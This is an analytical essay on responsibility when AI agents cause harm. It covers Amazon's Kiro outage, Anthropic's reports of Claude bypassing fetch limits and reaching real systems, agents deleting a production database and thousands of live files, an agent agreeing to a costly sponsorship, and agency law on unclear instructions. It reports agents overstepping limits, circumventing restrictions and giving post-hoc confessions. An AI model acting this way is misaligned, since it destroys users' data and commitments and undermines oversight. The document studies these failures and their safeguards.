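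Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, makes a similar charge against Amazon without using the term. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, writes that Amazon has laid off thousands of employees, pressed the rest to use AI tools, and then blamed people for not supervising the AI properly. The piece is polemical, and it offers no evidence that layoffs left this team short of reviewers. Its best observation is that Amazon published two demands for newspaper corrections within three weeks when the outages involved AI, although Quinn cannot recall it ever publishing one about a routine outage.

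The engineers only partly fit Elish's description. They had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, since they could have kept Kiro away from the live service or watched what it did. They are less to blame to the extent that others were responsible for the broad permissions and missing review. Without required review, the person running Kiro was solely responsible for stopping a bad change, and may have had no chance to see the deletion coming. Amazon also named no individual, and when an employer blames its own staff, the responsibility stays inside the company.

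That changes when a customer uses Kiro. If a customer gave Kiro too broad a role and lost a service, Amazon would give the same answer, that users configure what Kiro can do, but the blame would fall on the customer instead of Amazon. The customer did not build Kiro and cannot change how it chooses between a repair and a deletion. Amazon sells Kiro by subscription, so it has a commercial interest in an explanation that doesn't fault the tool, and that is a reason to ask for more evidence than it has given.

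### Anthropic blamed its model as well

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has described unwanted conduct by its own agents quite differently. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists four kinds and makes Claude the subject of each. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) recounts one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

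Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the company did not give the number of incidents or the share of test runs in which they occurred (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

The comparison with Amazon is imperfect because Kiro apparently used permissions that it had, while Claude in several of these cases got around a limit. Four earlier incidents, which Anthropic reported between July and September 2026, are closer to the outage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude was taking security tests built by an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations'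 real systems.

Anthropic could have stopped at the misconfiguration, as Amazon did. People had given Claude access it should not have had and had also told it something false, which is a better excuse than Kiro is known to have had. Instead, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents both to a failure of operational security and to problems of alignment, meaning how far a model does what its developers intend. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and that it showed what the company called recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The same incidents involved both a permission error and an interpretation error, so proof of a permission error is not evidence against an interpretation error.

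Anthropic has its own interests, since it presents itself as a safety research company and studies how its models misbehave. Making Claude the subject of every sentence can also hide people's roles. "Claude submitted a form" leaves out who gave Claude a live connection and who was supposed to be watching.

### What each company repaired

Amazon says it added numerous safeguards after the December outage. The one it names is mandatory peer review for production access. This is a good fix, and better than the words "user error" might suggest, because it changes the system rather than telling engineers to be careful. It guards against mistakes by people, scripts and agents.

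Review still depends on people reading the code carefully. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool. It found that 96 percent of respondents did not trust AI-written code to be functionally correct, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's shared record). Mandatory review should work better than voluntary checking, although a hurried colleague can approve a change without reading it.

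Anthropic also responded first by restricting access, even though it had attributed the conduct to the model. Rijo reports that the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. But Anthropic also treated the model itself as needing repair. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site Internetua, reports that the company does not yet consider its alignment training sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer.

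For an organisation that only uses agents, restricting their access may be enough, and it is often all the organisation can do. But Amazon also makes an agent, Kiro. Peer review inside AWS does not protect a customer whose own engineers give Kiro too much access. Making Kiro less likely to delete a live service would protect every customer, including those who set their permissions badly. Amazon's developers have little reason to make that change if they accept that December's outage was "not AI".

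## AI agents that deleted more than the user asked

In three incidents in 2026, AI agents deleted data that their makers' customers had not asked them to delete. A start-up lost its production database in April, a software developer lost about 48,000 files in September, and a law professor lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes in November. Many onlookers still blamed the software developer, mostly for having no backup.

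### PocketOS loses its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April it had an AI coding agent working on a routine task in its staging environment, a separate copy of the service used for testing. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day.

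The agent found that a credential did not match and set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It looked for a key that would allow this, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` command. In nine seconds, the command deleted the volume, which held the live customer database and its backups.

Accounts differ on which key the agent used. Crane writes that it was a Railway token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, and that PocketOS had created it only to add and remove web domains. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that it was a Railway token stored on the user's machine. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says instead that the agent found an AWS key.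 That is probably wrong, since it contradicts both PocketOS, which held the token, and Railway, which accepted it. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor.

Crane and Railway disagree about how much choice PocketOS had. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers over the account. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, some limited to a single project or environment, but admits that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

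The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data, apparently in full, about two days after the deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

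Crane blamed Cursor, which had advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and Railway, which had carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. He put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. Some Railway customers blamed Crane. In a forum thread started by sungkhum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one person replied that people should be fine if they don't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did". Posters also asked for keys with narrower permissions.

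Railway already knew its command was dangerous. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer wrote in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another thread on Railway's forum, that they had deleted the wrong production volume. An employee replied that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent, as the documentation said. Yet anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. After the incident, Railway added the same delay to the command.

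### 48,000 files behind 614 links

The September incident involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The details come from a Reddit post that is no longer online, and according to Cross's *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (2026), nobody has independently verified them. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says a developer was working on software that analyses historical stock options data. He asked Claude Code to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Cross quotes the instruction as "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original".

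Claude Code completed ten of eleven such tasks without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy called the mirror, which involved deleting old files. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but hold only the address of another folder.

Suppose `mirror\prices` is a junction that points to `live\prices`. A program that opens `mirror\prices` actually opens `live\prices`, because there is only one set of files. Deleting the junction removes only the pointer and leaves the files intact. But a program that clears a folder by opening every subfolder and deleting its contents will follow the junction and delete the live files. To prevent that, the program has to check whether each subfolder is a junction before opening it.

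According to a French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the clean-up script that Claude Code had written did not recognise the links and deleted about 55,550 files in 103 seconds. About 7,300 of them were meant to be deleted, but the other 48,218 were live. Claude Code then told the developer to stop and read its message, because it had broken something.

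The script also damaged the developer's local repository in Git, which records successive versions of files. The repository's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents and history were gone. It is unclear whether the developer recovered the files.

The post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. According to a bot's summary of the Reddit discussion, users harshly criticised the developer for neglecting basic practices, above all for not keeping copies on a remote service such as GitHub. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls the incident "a classic case of FAFO" in its subheading, using slang for a reckless person getting the result they should have expected.

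### A law professor's syllabus

William Baude, a constitutional law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude in early November to update the page numbers in an old set of class notes, and went to lunch. He came back to a message from Claude admitting that it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for autumn 2026 and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Claude asked whether Baude could restore the files through Dropbox or whether it should try to recover them itself. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), a Saudi newspaper report, says that Claude had found one wrong page reference but had not made the edits.

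Baude recovered everything from Dropbox and published the story as a warning. How Claude interpreted his request is unknown. Cross points out that neither the model nor the program it used to access his files is public, and suggests that the cause could be a misread instruction, a bug in Claude's file-handling tools or overly broad permissions. As with Kiro, broad permissions alone would not explain the deletion.

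### The incidents under the four labels

| | PocketOS | 48,000 files | Baude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction error | None known | None, unless the developer had added the links and not mentioned them | None |
| Interpretation error | Deleted a volume to fix a credential | Followed links out of the test copy | Deleted files during a page-number task |
| Permission error | Powerful token in a file the agent could read | Could delete live files as well as copies | Could delete files unrelated to the task |
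| Checking error | None known | None known | None |

The requests were short, but a competent human assistant would not have needed longer ones. Someone asked to correct page numbers does not need to be told to keep the syllabus. The developer even warned of the danger in advance, so failing to mention the links would have been a small omission.

The agents made different kinds of error. The PocketOS agent took a drastic step that nobody had suggested, in response to a problem it could have reported. Abdelwahab describes an agent as working from "an interpretation of a task", which can drift away from what the person asked. Claude Code seems to have understood both the goal and the limit, but it wrote a faulty script, which looks more like an ordinary software bug. Such a bug is normally the maker's fault. Here the product wrote the code on the spot and no one at Anthropic ever saw it, but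 the developer hadn't written it either, so there is little reason to shift the fault from the maker to him.

PocketOS and Railway share responsibility for the permission error. PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it, and Railway made it easy to create a token that could do far too much. This doesn't excuse the agent's use of it. The token was meant for managing web domains, and being able to delete a database with it didn't give the agent permission to do so, just as finding the key to a safe doesn't give a contractor permission to open it.

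The developer had also set a limit, but only in words. Crane argues that such instructions are advisory, and that the systems the agent acts on have to enforce the limit. Cross makes the same point about file permissions. They are right about what works, but it is hard to call relying on a plain instruction a serious error when the product's main selling point is that it follows them. A folder restriction might not have worked either, because if it had checked only the path, it would have accepted `mirror\prices` as part of the mirror.

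None of the three users had much chance to stop the deletions. The programmer in the DWIM story could interrupt the deletion after about half a dozen files, but at 500 files a second, Claude Code would have deleted thousands before anyone finished reading a warning.

### Responsibility for the missing backup

In judging the developer, Reddit users confused who caused the deletion with who could have made it harmless. If he had backed up his work to GitHub every evening, Claude Code would still have deleted 48,218 live files, but he would have lost an afternoon restoring them instead of the files themselves. The missing backup explains the size of the loss, so it can fairly reduce the sympathy or compensation he gets for the part he could have prevented, but it isn't evidence about whether the agent behaved properly.

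It is reasonable to treat backups as the user's duty, because only the user knows which files are irreplaceable, and disks fail and laptops get lost whether or not an AI agent is involved. The duty is heavier for a business that holds other people's records. The rental companies had no say in how PocketOS stored their reservations or which tools it used, so PocketOS cannot answer them simply by blaming Cursor or Railway.

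However, users can reasonably misunderstand what protects them. The developer had Git, which many people think of as a safety net, but a local Git repository usually sits in the same folder as the files it records, so one clean-up can destroy both. PocketOS had what Railway called backups, but Railway stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deleted them too. Crane admits that the sentence was there, although he calls it "buried". A careful customer could have found it, but a company that sells a feature as a backup should expect customers to rely on it.

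Railway also kept separate "disaster backups" off site, which appear to have saved PocketOS. Users cannot count on that kind of rescue. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped a database by running a command inside it asked Railway to recover it in the same way. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios", because the agent at PocketOS had deleted a whole volume, and Railway keeps safeguards for that.

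Baude lost nothing, because Dropbox had kept earlier versions of his files outside the folder Claude was working in. He may have planned for such an accident, or he may have been lucky, having used Dropbox only to reach his notes from two computers. The backup didn't make Claude's conduct any better, and someone who made the same request without Dropbox would have been no more responsible for the deletion. Compensation for lost data is a separate question, and the EU's new liability rules on it differ for private and professional use.

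### What a user accepts by clicking "approve"

Many agents ask before they run a command, so the company can say that the user agreed to the result. Sometimes this is fair. If the prompt reads "Delete the Fall 2026 syllabus?" and the user clicks yes, the user has made a checking error. But a click only shows that the user accepted what they could understand from the prompt.

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, published by a company that sells tools for isolating software, describes a case in which Claude produced this command during routine maintenance:

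`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are project folders. The last, `~/`, is the user's entire home folder, including their documents and photographs, and `rm -rf` deletes without asking again. A professional developer approving this command would have had a fair chance of noticing the problem, but could easily have missed it after a day of similar commands. Someone who had never used a command line would have had no real chance of noticing, so their approval would have involved little real consent.

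Even an expert could have approved the deletions in two of the 2026 incidents if asked. A prompt to clear out the mirror would have described what the developer wanted, without showing that links in the mirror led to files outside it. A prompt at PocketOS would have shown `volumeDelete` and a long identification number. The word "delete" ought to have alarmed anyone who had asked for routine work, but they could not have told from the number that the volume was in production. Approval is meaningful only if the system finds out what an action will affect and includes that in the prompt. In the mirror case, "This will delete 48,218 files outside the mirror" would have been enough.

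Often the agent does not ask for permission before it acts. Baude was at lunch, so either he had given permission in advance or the program did not require it. Claude Code has a setting called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which lets it run commands without asking. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion opened by tamnd, *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, remarks that the setting "does exactly what it says". Someone who turns it on in a folder with the only copy of their work has made a permission error. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user claims that Google's coding agent Antigravity wiped a hard drive while running commands automatically under its default configuration. If that is accurate, Google made the permission error, because it chose the default.

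### More prompts or fewer

In *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accept 93 percent of its permission prompts, and warned that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93 percent approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. Most requests are presumably harmless, and if one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9 percent of all requests. Measuring habitual approval would require data on how often people approve the dangerous ones, which the 93 percent figure does not provide.

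There is better evidence that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for beginners. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. This is sensible when an agent is writing code, which can be corrected later, but it fails for a deletion that finishes in nine seconds because the user has too little time to step in.

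The case for more prompts is that a single well-placed question could have prevented what happened to PocketOS that weekend. Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. This would also have helped the customer who picked the wrong volume on 13 April, apparently without using an agent.

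However, every additional prompt makes the others easier to ignore, as Norman's example of five hundred delete confirmations suggests. Prompts also remove much of the benefit of using an agent. Baude could not have gone to lunch if Claude had needed his approval for each file. And prompts give companies a convenient defence, since each one lets the company say that the user agreed.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the strongest argument against prompts applies to all actions except the few for which the case for prompts is strongest. An agent that edits a copy inside a sandbox, a closed-off area from which it cannot reach other files, rarely needs to ask. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) that sandboxing cut prompts by 84 percent in its own use. Users are more likely to read a prompt if they see one only once a week.

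Railway delays deletions by 48 hours instead of asking for confirmation. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts rely on Railway's commands running as soon as they arrive, so a request for confirmation could leave a script waiting for a person who isn't there. The delay lets the script carry on and gives its owner two days to notice a mistake. For deletions, a delay is usually better than a confirmation prompt, because people are much better at recognising a loss than at predicting one from a line of code. A delay cannot help with actions that take effect at once outside the system, such as sending an email.

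### Why an agent's apology is weak evidence

All three agents admitted fault. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed instead of verifying and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane calls this a confession and treats it as an on-the-record statement. Claude told Baude that it had deleted his files "through my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

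A person who confesses can draw on some memory of what they were thinking, though people are often wrong about their own reasons. A language model composes its explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation, which by then includes the command, the rules and an upset user asking what happened. Unless it wrote down its reasoning at the time, it has no record of why it chose the command. It is likely to apologise for carelessness whatever the cause. If a bug in a file-handling tool had deleted Baude's syllabus, Claude might well have apologised in the same words.

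*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that an agent's behaviour is not reliable evidence of the mental states that the same behaviour would indicate in a human. The argument is conceptual, not experimental, and does not depend on whether agents have inner lives. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* similarly warned readers that some details of the incident came from the chatbot itself.

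Still, these messages are useful as reports of what happened. Claude told Baude which files were missing before he had noticed anything, and he could check them against his folder. Claude told the developer to stop, which is the right advice after an accidental deletion because further work can overwrite data that might be recoverable. Claude stopped and told the user in both cases, although Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, whereas humans stop and ask for help.

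The explanations of why it happened deserve much less weight. The agent told Crane it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This matters for judging the agent, because mistaking a production volume for a test volume is a different error from ignoring the distinction. But the agent wrote this after the deletion, and a model making up a reason would probably write the same thing.

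Logs are better evidence than an agent's answer to an accusation because the system records them as events happen. Railway's records can show which token arrived with the request and when. A log on the user's machine can show which files the agent opened, what it ran, whether a prompt appeared and who answered it. In the September case, the clean-up script is also evidence, since any programmer could read it, or run it on a folder of worthless files, to see whether it follows junctions.

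Logs can also correct the user's account. One developer publicly accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping unsaved changes to a project, and later found that the cause was a tool the developer had built and left running. Logs cannot fully show why a model preferred one command to another. Reasoning that the agent wrote down before it acted can help, although it may be incomplete. It is a better guide than an apology because the agent wrote it before anyone had complained.

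## The agent that agreed to a sponsorship deal, and the law on unclear instructions

An AI agent that can send messages can make promises in its user's name, and other people may rely on them. This happened to Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny technology start-up in San Francisco. He wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland.

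One evening in January 2026, Heyneman asked an agent to arrange it and went to bed. Overnight the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event, texted them and tried to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least coffee with people Heyneman wanted to meet. It succeeded after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, but it also agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. The New York Times reported this in March 2026, and The Star republished the article as *AI agents* (2026).

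When Heyneman told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) to attend. It is unclear how much of that the agent cost him, since he might have had to pay something to attend anyway.

Heyneman had authorised the agent to find contacts, write to them and negotiate for a slot or meetings, but not to agree to a sponsorship. The article reports that the agent went against his original instructions but doesn't quote them, so the agent may have broken an explicit limit on spending, or it may have guessed because he had said nothing about money. Either way it made an interpretation error, because a competent human assistant would not commit the founder of a tiny company to a five-figure bill without asking.

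There was probably a permission error too, since the agent could send messages that nobody had reviewed. Andrew Lee, whose company Shortwave makes Tasklet, the tool Heyneman used, recommends letting a bot draft any number of emails but not send any until they have been checked. This would have prevented the deal, though Shortwave was better placed than any customer to make it the default. Heyneman was also experienced with agents. He told Hoffman (2026), in *An entrepreneur’s 13 hours in Davos jail*, that he had run them 43,000 times the year before in Cursor, the coding tool. But a programmer can usually correct a coding agent's mistakes before anyone else sees them, while a text message to a stranger can't be taken back once the agent sends it.

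### When an agent's reading binds the person who gave the order

Riedl and Desai (2025) note in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer science and law both recognise the problem of under-specified instructions. The relevant law is agency law, which covers cases where one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act for them. An agent in this legal sense is a person or a company.

The classic case on ambiguous orders is *Ireland v. Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to a firm in Mauritius that it could ship him 500 tons of sugar within a price limit. He added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped the firm get a suitable ship. The firm could find only about 400 tons at that price, and shipped it. Livingston refused the sugar, arguing that he had ordered a single cargo of roughly 500 tons. The firm had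 understood the order to mean that it should send what it could get.

Judges in the lower courts had disagreed about what the letter meant, which was good evidence that it was ambiguous. The House of Lords ruled against Livingston because his order could be read either way and the firm had chosen one reading in good faith. American courts adopted the rule. In *Kinnear v. Powell*, a New York court wrote in 1893 that a principal in this position cannot "disown and dishonor the act of the agent".

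Under this rule, the person who gives an unclear instruction bears the resulting loss. Livingston could have written a clearer letter, but a firm in Mauritius that wrote back to ask what he meant would have waited weeks for a reply while the price of sugar changed.

Suppose Heyneman had given the same request to a human assistant. The rule would protect an assistant who arranged coffee instead of a speech, since Heyneman had asked for either. It would probably protect one who paid a modest registration fee, but it is much less likely to protect one who agreed to the sponsorship. The Mauritius firm, by contrast, kept to Livingston's price limit, and the dispute was about quantity. Conferences do sell speaking slots to sponsors, so an assistant who knew the events business might reasonably suggest sponsorship to Heyneman, but it would not be reasonable to agree to it at that price without his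 approval.

### When an agent has to ask first

A century later, the English Court of Appeal's *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983) limited the rule. A Singapore company had sold cloves to Indian buyers, who learned that the ship and its cargo were lost. The buyers got an Indian court to stop Punjab and Sind Bank from paying under its letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. European Asian Bank, which had already paid out on the documents, sued for the money.

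Lord Justice Robert Goff said that not everyone who misreads a document in good faith can hold its writer to the misreading. If "the ambiguity is patent on the face of the document", an agent who has time may have to get the instructions clarified before acting. He mentioned modern communications as a reason. A bank with a telex machine could easily ask for clarification, which had been impractical for the firm in Mauritius.

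The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Credit Agricole Indosuez v Banque Nationale de Paris* (2001) shows that failing to ask about an unclear instruction can be expensive. Credit Agricole had issued a letter of credit for up to $1.33 million, which Banque Nationale de Paris (BNP) was to handle in Singapore. One clause seemed to combine two incompatible kinds of credit. Under one, the seller would wait 180 days for its money. Under the other, BNP could pay at once and reclaim the money from Credit Agricole later, even if the seller turned out to be a fraud. BNP paid the same day. Two months later, Credit Agricole discovered that the buyer and seller were conspiring to defraud banks, and refused to reimburse BNP.

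The court decided that the credit required the seller to wait for payment, and that the Singapore bank had probably known this. It added that even if the bank had been unsure, the ambiguity was so obvious that any reasonable banker would have asked. The court called the payment "undue haste" and left the bank with the loss.

The UK Supreme Court restated the law on unclear instructions to banks in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* in 2023. Its example was a customer who sent a telegram to stop a cheque, with the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. In 1926, the Court of Appeal thought the bank should have noticed the discrepancy and asked the customer about it. The House of Lords found that the bank had not been careless, but didn't dispute that banks must take care over unclear instructions.

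Philipp herself had given her bank clear instructions to send money to fraudsters who had deceived her. The Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to question those instructions. A bank that receives a clear order from its customer is therefore much like a literal system. It has to use judgement only where the order is unclear or leaves it some choice.

Heyneman's request left the agent a great deal of choice. Once the businessman named a price, the obvious question was whether Heyneman would pay it, and nothing in his request settled that. The agent could have messaged Heyneman to ask and told the businessman to expect an answer in the morning. If the offer had expired overnight, Heyneman might have lost the slot, but missing a speech would have harmed him less than a bill he could not pay.

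### What the agent knew, and what the businessman believed

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) is the main US summary of these rules. It is not legislation, but courts often follow it. Under it, an agent may do what the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, and may take steps necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning applies even if the words suggest something else. If not, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the instructions in context, given the facts the agent has notice of and its duty to act in the principal's interest.

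A human assistant who knew that Heyneman's company was tiny would have had strong reason to doubt that he wanted to spend $31,000. It is less clear what an AI agent "has notice of". If Heyneman had connected it to his email and accounts, it could have searched years of records in seconds for signs of his budget. A court that applied the test by analogy might expect more of such an agent than of a new human assistant, who would have had to ask.

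An agent without actual authority can also bind a principal who led an outsider to reasonably believe the agent had it. Agency lawyers call this apparent authority. It protects people like the Swiss businessman, who could not see Heyneman's instructions.

Deborah DeMott, the reporter who drafted this Restatement, does not think AI systems are agents in the legal sense. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews a forthcoming article in which she calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Legal agency is a relationship between two persons, and software is not a person. DeMott still thinks apparent authority could help outsiders who deal with such a tool. Mik doubts it, because the doctrine assumes that the outsider sees two parties, and someone using a shop's chatbot probably thinks they are dealing with the shop. The businessman may not have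 known that he was texting with software, in which case he would have thought Heyneman had agreed personally.

Treating the AI as a tool may leave the user worse off than treating it as a human assistant. If a human assistant had made the deal without authority, Heyneman could have argued that the deal did not bind him. If the agent was only his tool, its messages look like his own, and he may have to rely on the narrower rules about mistake. The businessman would have a stronger case if he reasonably believed the offer than if he knew or should have suspected that something had gone wrong.

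No court has ruled on the deal, and a court that did might well apply Swiss law instead of English or American law. Heyneman at least told the organisers that he couldn't pay. Delay can be dangerous for a principal. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the High Court of Australia accepted that a jury could treat principals' silence as assent to contracts their agents had made provisionally.

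### An agent that cannot be sued

A human agent who exceeds their authority can be liable to the principal for losses, and usually to the outsider as well, because the agent implicitly promised that they had authority. This liability gives the agent a reason to be careful, and gives the principal and the outsider someone to claim against besides each other.

Neither could sue Tasklet. *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, points out that AI agents cannot pay damages or appear in court. *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (Hoppe, 2026) describes the same problem, that software can move money without becoming legally responsible for what it does. The user, the outsider or a company that supplied the agent has to bear the loss.

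The threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter the software either. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that the usual ways to keep human agents in line, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may work poorly on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot easily interpret. But Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software engineering can address several of these concerns, perhaps better than the law disciplines people. They point to client-server architectures, in which one program sends a request and another decides whether to carry it out.

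This works well for payments. If an agent tries to pay a $31,000 bill, the bank's server can refuse or ask the account holder. But Heyneman's agent made a promise in a conversation and never had to send any money, so a spending limit on his card would not have stopped it.

### Input errors that nobody had a chance to correct

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, covers errors made with automated systems. It calls a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent". Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it at the time. The official commentary treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it, who is normally responsible for the results.

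The act makes an exception for a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose a customer means to order 100 chairs but types 1,000, and the shop's website accepts the order. The customer can escape the order if the website gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also tell the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the chairs, and not have used or benefited from them. If the website showed "1,000 chairs" on a confirmation page and the customer clicked "buy", the exception does not apply.

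The exception depends on whether the customer had a fair chance to catch the mistake, as with a checking error. The shop also benefits under the exception if it adds a confirmation page, which it can do far more easily than customers can stop mistyping.

However, the exception does not help Heyneman, because the electronic agent was his own and the other party was the businessman himself. If the businessman had typed 2,400 francs instead of 24,000 and Heyneman's agent had accepted immediately, the businessman might have been able to use the exception. The drafters had in mind a person dealing with a company's machine, not someone whose own machine makes a deal while they sleep. If both sides had used agents, neither could have relied on the exception, because no individual would have made the error in dealing with the other side's program.

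Extending the exception as it stands to Heyneman would be hard to justify. A shop can fairly lose an order if its own website didn't ask the customer to confirm it. But the Swiss businessman had no control over Tasklet, so there is less reason for him to lose the deal because it lacked a confirmation step. The reasoning behind the exception better fits a claim against Shortwave, if its product made the commitment without giving Heyneman a chance to see it first.

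### Yao's three kinds of interaction

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) offers a way to divide fault among users, developers and deployers. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan together. In a joint plan, each person's part fits with the other's, and both adjust as they go. Yao does not think that AI agents really share plans with people, but they behave enough like partners that users trust them and watch them less. Harm can follow when the agent's plan departs from the user's.

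Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction:

- *Pure tool use.* The person controls each step, as with a calculator or a search engine. The usual rules on defective products and inadequate warnings apply.
- *Collaborative planning.* The person and the AI divide the work. The person may set a goal and leave the means to the AI, as Heyneman did. Or the AI may advise and the person act, as when lawyers in the American case *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.
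- *Autonomous drift.* The AI pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Yao's example, based on lawsuits against the chatbot company Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that gradually encourages a vulnerable user to self-harm.

Yao applies an old rule about employees to drift. An employer is usually liable for harm employees do in the course of their work, including on a small detour, but not when they abandon the job for business of their own, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao treats drift as a frolic by the software. Under this approach, the user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that allowed it.

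To tell the kinds apart, a court would examine the log of what the user typed and what the agent did, and ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal? Heyneman did.
2. Do the logged subgoals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step? They probably do, since the sponsorship seems to have been a means of getting the slot.
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had? The agent could send messages, but it is not public whether Heyneman had let it make financial commitments.
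4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? High-risk steps include those that are irreversible, affect outsiders or have legal consequences. A promise to pay a stranger $31,000 is at least the latter two.

Based on these answers, Yao classifies Davos as collaborative planning, not drift. The agent used unauthorised means to pursue a goal that Heyneman had authorised. Under Yao's approach, the developer, tool provider or deployer could be liable if the agent was able to negotiate payment terms without spending caps, limited authority or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket power to make contracts or payments.

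A single incident can include both collaborative planning and drift. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on the maintainer after its code was turned down. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, suggest fixes and blog. Yao treats that delegation as collaborative planning, but thinks the agent began to drift when it wrote the attack. Classifying each step is more useful than classifying the whole incident, because the operator may be responsible for letting the agent blog unsupervised without having asked for anything like the attack.

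### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers, named after the "reasonable person" of negligence law. The standard requires four features. The agent must describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. It must show its sources and how uncertain it is when it gives advice that people might act on. It must check during long tasks that it is still pursuing what the user wants. The developer or deployer must keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed.

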